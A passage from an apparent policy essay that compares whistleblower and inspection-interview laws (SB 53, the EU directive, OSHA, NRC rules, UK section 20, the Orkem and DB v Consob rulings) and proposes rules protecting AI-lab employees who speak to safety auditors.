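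SB 53 might have protected Korbak's warnings inside the company. It covers an employee who reasonably believes that a developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Such a risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The employee must show that the warning contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. In a case like Korbak's, OpenAI would have to give a court the details it has not given the public.

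SB 53 also requires large developers to let these employees report dangers anonymously inside the company and to update them monthly on the investigation. But an engineer who builds training software and notices a dangerous model may not count as "responsible" for the risk, in which case these provisions don't cover her.

The European directive protects more people. It applies to anyone who learned of a breach through their work and had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true. That probably includes an embedded evaluator as well as an engineer. They can report to the authorities without telling the company first. If the employer later punishes them, it has to prove that it did so for another, justified reason.

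The directive can also protect conversations with auditors. An employer may appoint an outside party to run its internal reporting channel, and the recitals name auditors as one possibility. If OpenAI appointed Apollo, an employee in OpenAI's Dublin office who told Apollo about a suspected breach of the AI Act would have legal protection. An engineer in San Francisco could send the same report to the AI Office in Brussels but would have trouble enforcing European employment rights against a Californian employer.

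The American bill would cover employees who report that a company failed to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger from AI, even if the company broke no law. This matters because there are still few AI safety laws. An employee who lost her job for such a report could complain to the Department of Labor, and then sue if the department took too long. She could get her job back with double back pay. Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in the Senate, and it has a companion in the House. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill will lapse if this Congress doesn't pass it.

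Lawmakers could close the gap for auditors fairly easily by adding qualified safety auditors to the list of people employees can tell. They would have to define "qualified" carefully, or a rival company could set up an auditing firm and ask for secrets.

### Private interviews in factories and nuclear plants

In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 lets a workplace safety inspector "question privately" any employer or employee during an inspection, which means workers can talk without their employer present. The inspector decides whom to approach, so the company can't limit interviews to employees it has picked.

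The protection against retaliation is weaker. If a company punishes a worker for talking to an inspector, the worker has just 30 days to complain to the Department of Labor, and only the department can sue the employer under the Act. An engineer who gets a bad review after talking to an auditor might not be able to tell within 30 days whether the two were connected.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants, has stronger rules. Its inspectors can consult workers privately, and any worker can privately report a possible violation to an inspector. Resident inspectors, who work at the plant, get access "equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", which is close to what Altman promised for AI. Plant staff must not announce an inspector's arrival unless the inspector asks them to. By contrast, Apollo's agreement requires the evaluator to alert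 the company when an unapproved employee wants to talk.

The NRC also bars employers from using contracts to stop or discourage workers from giving it information. Nuclear workers have 180 days to complain of retaliation to the Department of Labor, and can take the case to federal court if the department hasn't decided it within a year.

Even in a private interview, a worker may not want to say anything that hurts the plant if the same lawyer represents them both. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can exclude that lawyer from an interview under subpoena, but only if it has concrete evidence that the lawyer's presence would obstruct the investigation. The worker can then choose another lawyer. This is a sensible compromise, since a worker facing hard questions should have legal advice from someone who isn't also advising her employer.

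NRC inspectors work for the government, and leaking what they learn can be a crime. A developer may have less reason to trust a private evaluator, who could work for a competitor next year. That risk is a reason for strict confidentiality terms and a cooling-off period, but it doesn't explain why the company needs to know which of its engineers spoke.

### Britain's compelled interviews

Under section 20 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, British workplace inspectors can require anyone who seems likely to have relevant information to answer questions and sign a declaration that their answers are true. The person can choose someone to accompany them, and the inspector decides who else may be present. It is an offence to refuse to answer or to stop someone else from answering.

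In exchange, prosecutors can't use the answers as evidence against the person who gave them, or against that person's spouse or civil partner. Suppose an engineer turned off a model's monitoring, and an inspector with this power asked her who did it. She would have to say that she did, but prosecutors couldn't use that answer as evidence against her if she were later on trial. The subsection doesn't stop them from using it against her employer.

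Government inspectors legally required Ernest Saunders, the former chief executive of the brewer Guinness, to answer questions about a takeover. Prosecutors later spent three days reading his answers to the jury. In *Saunders v. United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights held that this use of his answers had violated his right to a fair trial.

Section 20 has two gaps that an AI law should avoid. It covers the engineer's answer but not other evidence that the answer leads to, such as a log showing her password. It also doesn't cover discipline at work, so her employer might still dismiss her for what she admitted.

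A private auditor cannot compel anyone to answer, but a developer can order its staff to cooperate. This could be the worst arrangement for the engineer, because she would have to answer or risk her job, and no rule like section 20 would stop a prosecutor from obtaining the auditor's notes. The FRONTIER Act would let officials request auditors' supporting materials, so its sponsors should add a rule on how the government may use interview notes.

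### What a company need not admit

Companies have a narrower protection of their own in Europe. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), the European Commission suspected a French chemical company of joining a thermoplastics cartel and ordered it to answer questions. The Court of Justice held that the company had no general right to silence. It had to supply facts and documents, even if they helped to prove the case against it. But the Commission could not force it to give answers that amounted to admitting it had broken the law, because the Commission had to prove that itself.

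The Court therefore upheld questions about when meetings took place and who attended, but struck out questions that would have made the company admit to an agreement to fix prices. The same principle should apply to requests under the AI Act, because they can also lead to large fines. The Commission could ask OpenAI when its agents had reached the internet during tests and which managers had known, but it could not require an answer to "Why did you fail in your duty to assess this risk?"

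*Orkem* limits a safety auditor very little. She needs to know what the model did and how the company responded, and she can decide for herself whether the response was good enough. A company that cited *Orkem* to withhold test scores would be misreading it, because scores are facts.

Individuals have more protection than companies. Italy's financial regulator fined a man €50,000 for refusing to answer questions about suspected insider dealing. In *DB v Consob* (2021), the Court of Justice held that authorities can't penalise a person for refusing to give answers that might expose them to criminal punishment, or to fines severe enough to count as criminal. An official who asked OpenAI's engineers about an incident would therefore have to treat each engineer's duty to answer separately from the company's.

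### A fair interview rule

These regimes and the dispute at OpenAI suggest what a fair rule would contain:

1. The auditor chooses whom to interview, and any employee can approach the auditor without the company's knowledge. The auditor can hide who came forward by interviewing everyone on a team for about the same length of time.
2. Managers and company lawyers stay out of the room. The employee can bring a colleague or her own lawyer.
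3. The company states in writing that staff may discuss anything relevant to the audit, including trade secrets, with the auditor. The auditor must keep those secrets.
4. The company may not punish anyone for talking to the auditor, or search messages and phones to find out who did. If it dismisses someone soon after an interview, it has to prove that it had another reason.
5. An employee can refuse to talk to a private auditor, and the auditor doesn't report the refusal to her employer. If a regulator compels her to answer, neither prosecutors nor her employer can use the answer against her, unless she lied.
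6. The auditor can publish what staff said without the company's confirmation, as long as the report labels it as unconfirmed, leaves out trade secrets, and includes the company's reply.

The last item would replace Apollo's attestation rule. A report could say, "Two engineers told us that the monitoring was off for two days; the company disputes this." Readers could discount the claim if the company gave a convincing explanation. If only one person could have known a detail, the auditor would have to get that person's permission to use it or leave it out, even if it was important.

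Developers would probably object most to the fourth item, because it could make it harder to dismiss someone who had leaked secrets. But if an engineer emailed a model's weights to a friend and booked an interview with METR the next day, the company could still dismiss her by showing a record of the email, as long as it hadn't found the email while trying to learn who had talked to the auditor.
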